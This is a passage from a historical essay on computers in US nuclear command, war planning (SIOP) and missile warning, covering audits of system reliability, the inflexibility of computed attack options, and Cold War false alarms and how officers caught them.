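# Computers in Nuclear Command and War Planning, and the Human Power to Override Them

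## What computers do in nuclear command, and what it means to override them

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, computers, communications and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the orders. American documents often call it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. Computers became part of it in the 1950s, first to track bombers on radar, then to warn of missiles, and soon also to calculate war plans and route messages. The decision to fire has almost always formally stayed with a person.

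Overriding a computer means rejecting or reversing its output in time to change what happens. An official may have the formal right to do this but lack the time, evidence or inclination. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where congressional auditors examined the military's computers and published their findings. The Soviet Union published nothing comparable, and *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) could not establish whether Soviet warning systems had failed as the American ones had.

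### From the sensor to the launch crew

A land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A state that wants to fire back before the warheads land must detect the attack, assess it, decide how to respond and launch its own missiles within that time.

Satellites give the earliest sign of an attack. Their infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's engine within seconds of launch, but computers must process the signal before anyone can read it, and the processed data arrive some minutes later. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain detect the missiles themselves within about 15 minutes, roughly halfway through the flight. Heat and radio echoes are different physical effects, so something that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor is unlikely to cause the same one in the other. American procedure therefore required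 both kinds of detection before officers treated an attack as confirmed, a rule known as dual phenomenology.

Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado turned the signals into information for officers about how many missiles there were, where they came from and where they were heading. Other machines passed the result to the Pentagon and to the Strategic Air Command, which at the time controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. According to Borning, duty officers assessed it in up to three stages. The first, a Missile Display Conference, was fairly routine. The second, a Threat Assessment Conference, was more serious and brought in the senior officers on duty. The third, a Missile Attack Conference, brought in the president, and the United States had never called one when Borning wrote.

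Only the president may order the use of American nuclear weapons, an arrangement called sole authority. He chooses from attacks that planners have prepared in advance. From the early 1960s to 2003, these were the options in the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). Staff turn his choice into a short coded order, and crews carry it out if its codes match the ones they hold.

That last check lets the crew confirm that the order is genuine, but not that the attack is real. So only the officers who assess the warning and the leader they brief have a chance to reject a false one. If radar confirmation comes at minute 15, the conference, briefing, decision, transmission and launch must all fit into the remaining 15 minutes.

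Many missiles allow less time, including those fired from submarines off an enemy's coast. The Soviet Union would have had 12 minutes or less against the U.S. Pershing II missiles based in Western Europe in the 1980s. Klare (2020), in *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, describes newer missiles, some of which might carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, with flights as short as five minutes. Much of such a flight could be over before an officer had anything to assess, and if the missile could carry either kind of warhead, the officer would still not know which was coming.

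### How computers entered the chain

The United States Air Force began operating the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) in 1958. Radars sent their data over telephone lines to very large computers, which drew the tracks of aircraft on screens. Operators selected a track with a light gun, decided whether it was hostile and assigned an interceptor, and the computer calculated the interceptor's course. Because a bomber coming over the Arctic took hours to arrive, an operator who doubted a track had time to telephone the radar site or send a fighter to look.

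In January 1958 the Secretary of Defense approved the first big missile-warning radars, the first of them to be at Thule in Greenland. Officers in the warning centre could not send a fighter to look at a ballistic missile, so from then on their only information about an attack came from sensors and computers.

Meanwhile the military commands were acquiring their own computers. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 158 computer systems at 81 locations in the 1960s, running 30 different general-purpose software systems (GAO, 1979). The Pentagon called this federation the World Wide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS, pronounced "wimex"). It included sensors, command posts, computers and communications networks (Pearson, *The World Wide Military Command and Control System*, 2000). Its purpose was to bring warning and intelligence to the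 president and the Secretary of Defense and to carry their directions to the forces (GAO, *The World Wide Military Command and Control System*, 1979).

The Pentagon bought 35 standard Honeywell computers in the early 1970s, for $55.9 million, to standardize its patchwork of systems. They were a poor choice because the machines and their software suited batch processing, in which jobs wait in a queue and run one after another, whereas a commander in a crisis needs answers at once. GAO's follow-up audit, *The World Wide Military Command And Control System* (1980), cites a comparison of two programs that retrieved the same data about the state of the forces. The official program took up to 20 minutes, while a non-standard one that users preferred took a few seconds.

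The network that joined the computers was less reliable still. In March 1977, six sites used a prototype of it in an exercise called Prime Target. At four of them, an average of 62 percent of sessions ended in a hardware or software failure. Borning's often-repeated figure, that only 38 percent of attempts to use the system succeeded, is evidently the remainder from the same measurement.

The Pentagon objected that the auditors had used the first and worst of three exercises and had left out the successful log-ons, which made up 707 of 772 attempts at the four sites. It also said that a user might complete hundreds of transactions before a session failed. That last point is a good one, and it makes "38 percent successful" too harsh a summary. The log-on objection was weaker, because when GAO recalculated using only the sessions that had begun, the share ending in failure rose to 67 percent.

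The Pentagon and GAO were partly arguing about different quantities. The Pentagon reported that the network had been available 95.5 percent of the time during a crisis in Guyana in November 1978. GAO replied that availability is not the same as reliability. If a site has seven components in series, and each works 99 percent of the time, the whole site works with probability 0.99⁷, or about 93 percent. A task that needs six such sites depends on 42 components, which all work with probability 0.99⁴², or about 66 percent. GAO used this example to show how good components can form an unreliable chain, not to measure the real network.

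During the Guyana crisis, a power cut threw the Joint Chiefs of Staff's crisis team out of a computer conference. When the team tried to return, the software still listed it as signed on and rejected the second sign-on. The team was out of contact for more than an hour. In Nifty Nugget, a 1978 exercise, Army participants found that the data in the system were on average 8 to 12 hours old. In a Pentagon survey based on 272 interviews in 1979, users did not regard the system as adequate in a fast crisis. They blamed late and inaccurate reports from the field more than they blamed the machines.

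The Strategic Air Command declined to connect its main computer to the network because the network could not protect the SIOP data held there, so these failures do not show that the nuclear war plan crashed two times in three. But NORAD's missile-warning system did use the standard computers, and in 1981 GAO named them, together with fragmented management, as a cause of the system's problems. The failures also matter for override more generally, because an officer who doubts a screen has to ask someone with another source of information, and headquarters used WWMCCS to ask one another. Even a telephone call could fail. Borning retells the story of a general in charge of NORAD's combat operations who picked up the special line to the Pentagon to show it to a visitor and heard nothing, because he did not know that he had to dial 0 for the operator.

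Repair was slow. In October 1981, GAO's audit *The World Wide Military Command And Control Information System* reported that the Pentagon expected modernization to take ten more years. The United States is now rebuilding its nuclear command system again. Klare cites a 2019 official estimate that this will cost $77 billion over a decade, and expects artificial intelligence to be used in almost every part of the system.

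### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Governments usually describe the human role with the phrase "human in the loop," which comes from control engineering. The definitions in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* go back to a 2012 Pentagon text. A person is in the loop when the weapon system cannot engage a target until a human operator has selected and authorized it. A person is on the loop when the system acts without approval but the person supervises it and can stop it. In a fully automated system, the person is out of the loop.

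The practical difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop is what happens when the person does nothing. There is no launch if the human is in the loop, but the action goes ahead if the human is on the loop. An operator may do nothing because he agrees with the action, but he may also be confused or dead.

All five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in some form. But the Arms Control Association notes that there are no agreed definitions or limits for the use of AI tools in nuclear operations. Terms such as "in the loop" do not help much, because they specify whose approval the system needs but not what that person knows, how long they have to decide or what else they could choose. A president who approves a launch because of a false radar picture is in the loop by every definition.

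### Five ways to lose the power to override

People can lose the power to override at any link of the chain, and for quite different reasons.

1. No human step exists. The plainest case is a system that launches by itself. Klare discusses a proposal by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin for an American system with predetermined responses that would detect an attack, decide and direct the forces. But a human step can also be missing well upstream of the launch decision. Software now merges reports from many sensors into a single picture, a process called data fusion, and where nobody looks at the separate reports any more, nobody can reject the merger, even if a president still gives the final order.

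2. No time is left. The officer is right, and says so after the missiles have gone. Flight time sets the outer limit, but ordinary delays eat into it as well: a slow query, a lost connection, a leader who is hard to reach.

3. No evidence independent of the machine exists. Someone who can check a computer's output only against the same computer has no grounds for rejecting it. Adding a second sensor helps as long as nothing connects the two. Engineers often overrate this kind of independence. At the Browns Ferry nuclear power plant in Alabama in 1975, as Borning recounts, one fire in a tray of cables disabled a large number of redundant safety systems. Two sensors that feed one processor have a cable tray in common too.

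4. Nobody has prepared an alternative. A leader may distrust the response in front of him and find that the only other choice is to do nothing. Critics made this complaint about plans that provided only for all-out retaliation. More options on paper do not settle the matter, because options need communications. An order for all-out retaliation requires, in Borning's reckoning, a single bit of information plus the codes that prove it genuine. A limited or adjusted response requires far more, including damage reports travelling back to the leader over lines that may no longer exist.

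5. The person is not disposed to disbelieve. Here the time, the evidence and the alternative may all be present, and the official follows the machine anyway. Psychologists call the tendency automation bias. Klare worries about a president under pressure who accepts a computer's advice to retaliate without considering anything else. The political situation matters as well: Borning expected that officers would be less ready to put a warning down to computer error in a time of great tension, which is when a mistake would cost most.

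Requiring a person to approve every launch restores the human step but does not solve the other four problems. Remedies can also conflict. Waiting for radar provides independent evidence but uses up half of an ICBM's flight time.

### What there would be without computers

Defenders of automation have a strong argument, and Borning, a critic, grants its main premise that warning times are too short to do without computers. No staff of clerks could turn infrared readings into a count of missiles within minutes. Without computers, a leader would have no usable warning to control and would learn of the attack from the first explosions. Despite its network's evident faults, the Pentagon likewise told the auditors that nuclear planning, the monitoring of forces and aerospace surveillance could not be done without the computer support that WWMCCS provided.

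According to Klare, some advocates argue that AI could sort large amounts of sensor data faster than any staff and separate false warnings from real ones, which would restore some of the decision time lost to faster weapons. If this worked, officers would have more time than they do now to decide whether to override. Officers also make errors, and the power to override lets them dismiss true warnings as well as false ones.

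The argument is strongest for detection and processing, where engineers can check a system against real missile tests and space launches. It is weaker for judging what an enemy intends or recommending a response, because there has never been a nuclear exchange to learn reliable warning signs from, and war games are a doubtful substitute. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and wanted AI nearly everywhere else in the armed forces, flatly rejected the Lowther and McGiffin proposal in 2019.

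As far as the public knew when Borning wrote, the American and Soviet warning computers had never been through their most important test, a high alert on both sides at the same time. He thought it far too dangerous to create one just to test them. The known cases in which officers caught a false alarm are therefore weak evidence of how the same officers, with the same screens, would have done if both sides had already been preparing for war.

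## How nuclear war plans are calculated, and how the calculation limits a leader's choices

Staff officers have to prepare the president's attack options in advance. A large attack uses hundreds or thousands of weapons that must not destroy one another on the way to their targets, and nobody could arrange that while enemy missiles were in the air. The president can therefore usually choose only among options that planners thought of in peacetime.

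### From target list to coded option

*The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001) describes how the United States produced its nuclear war plan, the SIOP, in the 1990s. The president signed guidance on aims and limits. The Secretary of Defense turned it into an employment policy that set out the attack options and the types of target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expanded that policy into an annex of about 250 pages, which included the damage an attack had to achieve. Planners at the nuclear command in Omaha matched weapons to targets only after these steps.

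The planners start from a list of potential targets. For SIOP-62, the first SIOP, which took effect in April 1961, they cut a list of more than 80,000 to 3,729 installations. Many of these stood so close together that one explosion could destroy several, so the planners needed only 1,060 aimpoints, or "desired ground zeros." General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave President Kennedy these figures in September 1961. The text of his briefing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), became public in 1987, when the political scientist Scott Sagan published it with a few deletions by the censors.

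For each aimpoint, the planners record its location, the target's hardness and defenses, how soon a weapon must hit it, and how much damage they require. They then decide how many weapons to assign and which ones, down to a particular warhead on a particular missile or aircraft.

The strikes in a nuclear war plan depend on each other's timing. In SIOP-62, planners assigned targets first to ballistic missiles, then to forces based near the Soviet Union, and last to forces from the United States. The earliest weapons would hit the outer air defenses, and bombers would fly through the gap and attack deeper targets as they went. Planners also fixed the time over each target so that no crew would fly into an American explosion. As a result, a strike on one target often protected an aircraft on its way to another, and cancelling the strike would put that aircraft at risk.

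According to McKinzie and colleagues, computers test the finished SIOP by simulating it against a hypothetical Russian plan, and analysts estimate the damage, the deaths and the losses of American forces. The staff then write the options into the documents that the president and the crews use, so the president's order only has to identify an option.

### The arithmetic of required damage

The number of weapons on an aimpoint comes from a probability calculation. It starts with accuracy, which planners express as circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads will land on average. Suppose that misses scatter in the usual bell-shaped way, equally in all directions, and that a weapon destroys its target whenever it lands within a certain distance, the lethal radius. Then

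kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the result is 0.5, as the definition requires. If it is twice the CEP, the result is about 0.94.

A weapon must also survive until launch, get through the enemy's defenses and work. Damage expectancy takes in all of this:

damage expectancy = kill probability × survival before launch × penetration × reliability

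If several identical weapons succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one of *n* destroys the target is

1 − (1 − damage expectancy)^n

In an example with invented numbers, a warhead has a lethal radius of 300 meters against a target and a CEP of 200 meters. The ratio is 1.5, its square is 2.25, and the kill probability is about 0.79. With survival at 0.95, penetration at 0.95 and reliability at 0.85, the damage expectancy of one weapon is about 0.61. Two weapons give 0.84 and three give 0.94. If the guidance requires 90 percent, planners assign three weapons to the target. No leader has chosen that number, and the leader who eventually gives the order may never learn that two weapons would have given 84 percent.

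The size of the force depends heavily on the requirement itself. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, asked about the requirement when he visited Omaha in February 1961. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports the reply of Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, that lowering it from 90 to 70 percent would halve the force needed and raising it to 99 percent would double it. His figures fit the formula, in which the number of weapons is proportional to the logarithm of the permitted chance of failure. Reducing that chance from 10 percent to 1 percent exactly doubles the number of weapons, while raising it to 30 percent reduces the number to 52 percent of the original. In the illustrative case, rounding up to whole weapons, requirements of 70, 90 and 99 percent take two, three and five weapons respectively.

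The invented numbers are close to real ones. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* gives a computed radius of 137 meters for severe damage to the hardest type of Soviet missile silo by a 300-kiloton explosion at ground level, and an estimated accuracy of 91 meters for the American MX missile. The ratio is again about 1.5, which gives a kill probability of 0.79. But Minuteman III, the other land-based missile of the time, had an estimated CEP of 183 meters. With the same damage radius, its kill probability is only 0.32, and a planner would need nine warheads to reach 90 percent under the example's other assumptions.

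This sensitivity to accuracy explains why James Schlesinger, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued in 1972 that limited strikes on Soviet nuclear forces would be possible only with much more accurate missiles. If each silo requires nine warheads, an attack on many silos cannot be small.

The formulas simplify by assuming that damage stops at a sharp radius and that weapons fail independently. In practice, two missiles of the same design may share a defect, and one enemy warhead may destroy several bombers on a runway. The planners of SIOP-62 knew this and assigned weapons of different types, from different bases, to the same target. Yet, as Lemnitzer told Kennedy, the plan included no specific factor for the survival of the bases, although everyone expected the Soviet Union to attack many of them.

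### What the planners did not count

Burr reconstructs the requirements behind SIOP-62 from the passages that the censors left in. The planners apparently needed a 90 percent probability of each of three results: severe damage to nuclear forces, moderate damage to military and government control centres, and destruction of half the industrial floor space in the targeted cities. When McNamara asked how many weapons a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki would get under these rules, he was told three of 80 kilotons each, compared with the single 22-kiloton weapon that the United States had used to destroy Nagasaki.

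Part of the excess arose because planners counted only damage from blast. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, and Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, both complained that the damage criteria ignored heat, fire and radiation. Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, notes that the 1974 criteria still left out fire, and refers readers to Lynn Eden's book on the subject, *Whole World on Fire* (2004).

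Leaving out fire makes the calculated lethal radius too small, so planners assign more weapons than they need. If the true radius in the illustrative example were 400 meters instead of 300, one weapon would have a damage expectancy of 0.72 and two would reach 0.92. Planners would have added the third weapon only because they left out fire. They had some reason to do so, since fire depends on weather and on what there is to burn, and blast is easier to predict. Counting fire matters much more for cities and factories than for buried silos.

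The calculation also left out the effects of the extra weapons assigned as insurance. Planners assign three weapons to a target because they expect some to fail but cannot know which. In the example, each weapon has a 77 percent chance of surviving, getting through and exploding. All three explode 45 percent of the time, and an average of 2.3 explode on a single target. McNamara saw this problem at once. He reasoned that if four weapons were sent to an aimpoint to make sure one arrived, several probably would, and the fallout could be "fantastic." Burke also objected that the planners counted a weapon that missed as zero, although misses would "kill a lot of Russians and Chinese."

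There was a case for the high figures. General Nathan Twining, Lemnitzer's predecessor, thought that any error in a matter of national survival should be on the safe side. A Pentagon study concluded that the damage the forces on high alert would do to industrial sites met the level required by the guidance without greatly exceeding it. That may well be true, but the critics were objecting to the guidance itself, and the study showed only that the planners had followed it.

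The critics also suspected that the Strategic Air Command had a motive for setting high requirements. Burr's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* quotes Admiral Roy Johnson, a deputy director of the planning staff from 1961 to 1963, who thought the command liked them because they justified more forces and a larger budget. Johnson came from a rival service, so he was not a neutral witness. President Eisenhower, who had no stake in that rivalry, reacted in much the same way to his science adviser's report on the plan, weeks before he left office. He said that it "frighten[ed] the devil out of me," and wanted to cut the plan back to what deterrence required.

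### What Kennedy could choose

SIOP-62 had 14 options, but they differed mainly in how much time the forces had had to prepare, so a president could not use them to choose a different kind of war. Option 1 would immediately send the alert force of 1,004 delivery systems with 1,685 weapons. Option 14 assumed at least 14 hours of preparation and would send 2,244 systems with 3,267 weapons.

Kennedy could also choose whether to execute the plan before or after a Soviet attack. He could hold back strikes on the Soviet Union's European allies, except on their air defenses, and he could order the forces to spare a whole category of targets, such as cities. But Lemnitzer warned him of "grave risks" if he used only part of the plan, which was "designed for execution as a whole." He added that there was "no effective mechanism for rapid rework of the plan" once the order had gone out.

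Some of Lemnitzer's reasons were good. Later bombers depended on earlier strikes, and weapons held back might not survive for later use. After a Soviet attack, with headquarters and communications destroyed, only a simple response might work, and too many options could cause confusion.

His other argument is less convincing. He said a strike on military targets alone would have little humanitarian value, because fallout and the closeness of bases to cities would still kill many millions, and the Soviet leaders might not notice that the attack was limited. This was a fair description of SIOP-62, but partly because of the planners' own choices. According to Burr, the factors they fed into their computers included an average yield of 3.8 megatons, and they assumed that every weapon would explode at the surface, which produces the most fallout. The Army and the Navy had asked for limits on surface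 bursts in 1960, but the Air Force had seen no need for them. Assumptions meant to maximize damage to the target were then used as a reason why the president could not have a smaller attack.

China is the clearest example of how the plan limited a leader's choices. According to Burr, who draws on the historian Fred Kaplan, General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, asked at a briefing on the plan whether the United States could leave China out if China was not fighting. General Thomas Power, who directed the planning staff, replied that he hoped nobody would think of it, "because it would really screw up the plan." Shoup said that a plan that killed millions of Chinese when it was not their war was not a good plan. He then put his objection in writing and asked for routine ways to withhold strikes on particular countries.

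David Rosenberg, who wrote the first detailed history of these decisions, "The Origins of Overkill" (1983), called SIOP-62 a technical triumph. He also compared it to the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's notoriously inflexible war plan of 1914.

### Seven years to get a smaller option

McNamara did get changes to the SIOP. By late 1962, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018), it had two options for striking first and three for retaliating, and it included ways to withhold attacks on specific countries. A president could now do what Shoup had asked for. But the plan still required a 90 percent probability of severe damage and still assigned several weapons to each important target.

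President Nixon inherited much the same structure. The plan sorted targets into three tasks. Alpha covered nuclear forces outside cities, together with the top military and political control centres. Bravo covered other military forces outside cities. Charlie covered nuclear forces in cities and 70 percent of urban industry. Burr gives the approximate size of each option in 1971:

| Option | Tasks | Weapons | Installations |
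|---|---|---|---|
| Strike first | Alpha | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Strike first | Alpha, Bravo | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Strike first | Alpha, Bravo, Charlie | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliate | Alpha, Bravo, Charlie | 4,000 | 6,400 |
| Retaliate | Alpha, Bravo | 3,200 | 2,100 |

The smallest option used about three-quarters as many weapons as the largest. A president who rejected an all-out attack would still have had to fire about 3,200 weapons, unless he withheld strikes on whole countries or did nothing.

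Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, heard their first SIOP briefing on January 27, 1969, and found the options unbelievable as threats and unusable in the crises they expected. Kissinger began asking for smaller options. The Joint Chiefs replied that year that the SIOP was fine and that changing it would weaken it. In March 1970 Kissinger flew to Omaha to learn more about the plan. The commander there, General Bruce Holloway, reported afterwards that the briefers had deliberately not discussed certain aspects of it.

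A Pentagon panel worked on limited options in 1972, and an interagency study followed in 1973. At a meeting that August, Kissinger said that having only the option of killing 80 million people was the height of immorality. The director of the Joint Staff told him that expanding the options would take up to two years. Nixon signed the directive on January 17, 1974, and the revised plan, SIOP-5, took effect on January 1, 1976, more than a year after he left office.

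The calculation explains only part of the seven years. Officials spent the first five arguing about whether they wanted limited options and what these should be, and only the last two turning the directive into a plan. Some of the resistance was also sensible. General John Meyer, who had succeeded Holloway in Omaha, doubted that Soviet leaders in a crisis would regard any attack of more than a few missiles as limited. A study of command and control found that the United States could carry out a prepared attack well enough, but its command centres were not capable or survivable enough to run a limited nuclear war.

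Still, a two-year wait for a new option would limit the president's power to override the plans, because if he rejected every prepared option during a crisis, he could not get another in time.

### Whether faster planning solved the problem

The history supports one defense of the later system less than one might expect. Defenders can argue that all this describes an old technology, and that computers now do in hours what staffs once did by hand.

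In 1960 the Air Force argued that the Strategic Air Command in Omaha should run the planning, partly because it had the computers. A Navy inquiry that October concluded that the command used computers for less than 5 percent of the targeting work. Staff officers did the rest by hand. Even so, they finished SIOP-62 in under four months, from the Joint Chiefs' instructions in August to the plan's approval on December 2.

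Thirty years later, planning relied on a vast body of software but took far longer. McKinzie and colleagues put the usual time for producing a SIOP at 14 to 18 months, and the timeline for SIOP-94 at 67 weeks. SIOP-62 was rushed, so the comparison overstates the slowdown. But the later planners also had many more options to prepare and, in 1985, about 16,000 potential targets on their list. They most likely used the extra computing power to make the plan more elaborate rather than to finish it sooner.

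The software also made the plan harder to question. General George Lee Butler, who headed the command in Omaha at the end of the Cold War, described the SIOP as "an almost unfathomable million lines of computer software code." He said briefers typically reduced it to between 60 and 100 slides, which they presented in about an hour to the few senior officials with clearance. He thought presidents had only a superficial understanding of nuclear war planning and of what carrying out an attack would mean. Butler's account should be read with some caution because he became a prominent critic of nuclear weapons after he retired, but Holloway's account of Kissinger's visit is consistent with his. A leader who sees only the slides can choose between the options but has no way to challenge the assumptions that produced them.

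A study that began in 1993 recommended changes that would cut the planning timeline by as much as two-thirds. For SIOP-94, a cut of that size would have reduced the timeline to about 22 weeks, a great improvement for planners but still too slow to help a president in a crisis.

The reply is much stronger for smaller attacks. By 2001 the SIOP reportedly contained about 65 limited options, which used between 2 and 120 warheads, and planners had added "adaptive" options for unforeseen situations. A modern staff could plausibly plan a two-warhead strike quickly, because it needs no corridors through air defenses and little coordination with other weapons. This evidence suggests that a president in 2001 had choices that Kennedy and Nixon had lacked. The large attacks had changed less. The smallest major option still required more than a thousand warheads against Russian nuclear forces, and revising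 it during a crisis would still have been difficult because its parts depended on one another.

Faster computing also doesn't change the inputs. If the guidance requires a 90 percent chance of destroying a target and two weapons give 84 percent, a computer that assigns weapons in seconds will still assign three. In the late 1990s the Clinton administration wanted to offer Russia a limit of 2,500 strategic warheads, but military planners said they could not meet the existing guidance with that number. The administration then dropped some of the guidance's requirements for prevailing in a long nuclear war. That change, along with improved weapons and the removal of some Russian targets, made the smaller force sufficient.

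That episode is probably the best evidence that political leaders can overrule the calculation. They did it in peacetime, when they had months to act, by changing the goals the planners had to meet. They could not have done this in the half hour or less that a missile attack allows, when a president may also have to decide whether to launch on warning.

The military changed the SIOP's name to OPLAN 8044 in 2003 and replaced that plan with OPLAN 8010 in 2008. The later plans are just as secret, and little is public about the use of AI in nuclear war planning in 2025 and 2026. AI could search satellite images for new targets, or compare many more assignments of weapons than a staff could and so produce a new option during a crisis. This would give a leader more choices, which is different from advising on whether to attack. People would still have to set the required damage, decide whether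 to count damage from fire, and check the result. In the winter of 1960–61, Burke, Felt, Shoup and Eisenhower's science adviser found the faults in SIOP-62 by going through the plan and its rules over several weeks. Officers who received a new option ten minutes before the president needed it could not examine it that way.

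## How warning computers raise false alarms, and how people caught them

A missile-warning system has to distinguish missiles from everything else that gives off heat or returns a radar echo. American satellites compared each hot spot with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet launches, but other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look much the same. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the system for the Armed Services Committee after two false alarms in June 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explains that an insensitive system might miss a real launch, while a very sensitive one would flood officers with irrelevant detections. Engineers kept the sensitivity high, so officers had to sort out false indications every day.

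### What each command post could see

In 1980, four command posts watched for an attack: NORAD in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command near Omaha, the Pentagon's command center, and a reserve center in Maryland. Campbell (1985) reports in *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts* that satellites sent data to ground stations in Colorado and Australia, which processed it and forwarded it simultaneously to the main command posts.

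Only some sensors had this direct path. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which looked for missiles from submarines, fed all four posts. NORAD also sent the other three posts its own analysis of a submarine attack, so an officer in Omaha could compare two separately computed displays. The remaining radars, including the Arctic ones that would confirm an ICBM attack, reported only to NORAD, so the officer in Omaha depended on NORAD's computers for their readings.

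The sensors would also detect a real attack in a predictable order: first the satellites, then the coastal radars if submarines had fired, and several minutes later the Arctic radars. On June 21, 1978, the alarm came from PARCS, a radar in North Dakota that would see ICBMs only near the end of their flight. The conference about the alarm lasted seven minutes, and NORAD found a computer mistake. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told the White House in *Daily Report Item* (1978) that an attack had been very unlikely from the beginning, because PARCS was one of the last systems in the sequence.

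### The three conferences in practice

The missile display conference was the lowest of the three stages. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 of these conferences for routine reasons, or about seven a day. They held another 147, about two a week, because a detection might have meant a threat to North America. Each ended when the NORAD commander judged whether there was a threat.

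If he thought a threat was possible, the next stage was a threat assessment conference, which could include the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Calling one also set off the first measures to help the forces survive, which could include putting aircraft in the air. Hart and Goldwater count four of these conferences in those eighteen months. One concerned real missiles that Soviet forces launched from near the Kuril Islands in March 1980 as part of their training. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the range of possible flight paths for one missile, its "threat fan," covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

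Another false alarm began on October 3, 1979, when a radar in Oregon registered a falling rocket body as a missile from a submarine. That one apparent missile was enough for the Pentagon to telephone Colonel Odom at four in the morning. He later told Brzezinski that the call was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

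None of these alarms led to a missile attack conference.

### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

On October 5, 1960, the Thule radar in Greenland, which had just begun operating, detected the rising moon and reported it as a missile attack on the United States. According to Borning, the system reported the attack with 99.9 percent certainty.

A radar works out an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds. If the radar has sent more pulses in the meantime, it can match the late echo to one of those and place the object much too near. The 99.9 percent figure covered only the possibilities that the designers had considered when they specified the system, which did not include the moon. Thompson argues in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* that this problem has no complete cure. Even if the hardware is sound and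 the software does exactly what its specification requires, the specification will leave something out, because nobody can list in advance every circumstance that might produce a given reading.

Accounts differ on how quickly officers saw the mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that they quickly understood the alarm was false. Thompson writes that the Canadian air marshal in command took 15 to 20 minutes to show this. These radars gave only about 15 minutes of warning, so if Thompson is right, the officers knew the alarm was false only around the time the first warheads would have landed.

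No warning satellites existed yet to provide a second reading. In an often retold version of the story, the air marshal, Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York. Khrushchev was in fact there that week for the United Nations General Assembly, which would have made it an odd time for his forces to attack the United States. His visit was a sensible reason, unrelated to the radar, to doubt the warning.

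### Test data at NORAD, November 1979

On November 9, 1979, the screens at several command posts showed a mass Soviet attack. The error was hard to recognize from the display alone because its source was a simulation of such an attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that it had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles.

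Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the event to Carter in a memorandum that Odom (1979) forwarded under the heading *NORAD False Alarm*. Within 60 seconds, Brown wrote, officers in Omaha and at the Pentagon had noticed discrepancies that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. The satellites were also working and had detected no launches. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. By then the president's airborne command post had taken off without him, and NORAD had sent up ten fighters.

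Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The Archive, drawing on Scott Sagan, calls that a distortion. During a test, software that simulated an attack was running on NORAD's computers, and its output passed into the live warning display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure. Four months after the alarm, General James Hartinger was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

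NORAD knew that testing on the live system was risky and had asked for a separate computer, but it had not received the money. After the alarm it got a separate $16 million test facility, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). GAO told Congress that the Air Force had accepted the new warning computers in September 1979, two months before the alarm, although auditors had already reported their deficiencies.

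The sources disagree about several details:

- Duration. Brown gives less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that there was no attack, and says the data flowed for only three. These figures probably have different end points.
- Number of missiles. UPI (2019) reports hundreds, and a headline from the National Security Archive gives 1,400. Brown's figure of more than 200 counts only those from submarines.
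- Nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that ICBM crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had increased their alert. He had a department to defend, but he was writing a secret report to the president within two weeks of the event, and his account is probably the better one. Bomber crews did board their aircraft in June 1980, and later writers may have combined the two alarms.

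The largest disagreement is over how close the alarm came to the president. In his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996), Robert Gates, who had served on the White House staff and later ran the CIA, told a story he had heard from Brzezinski. In that story, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and told him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call he raised the number to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called again to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing.

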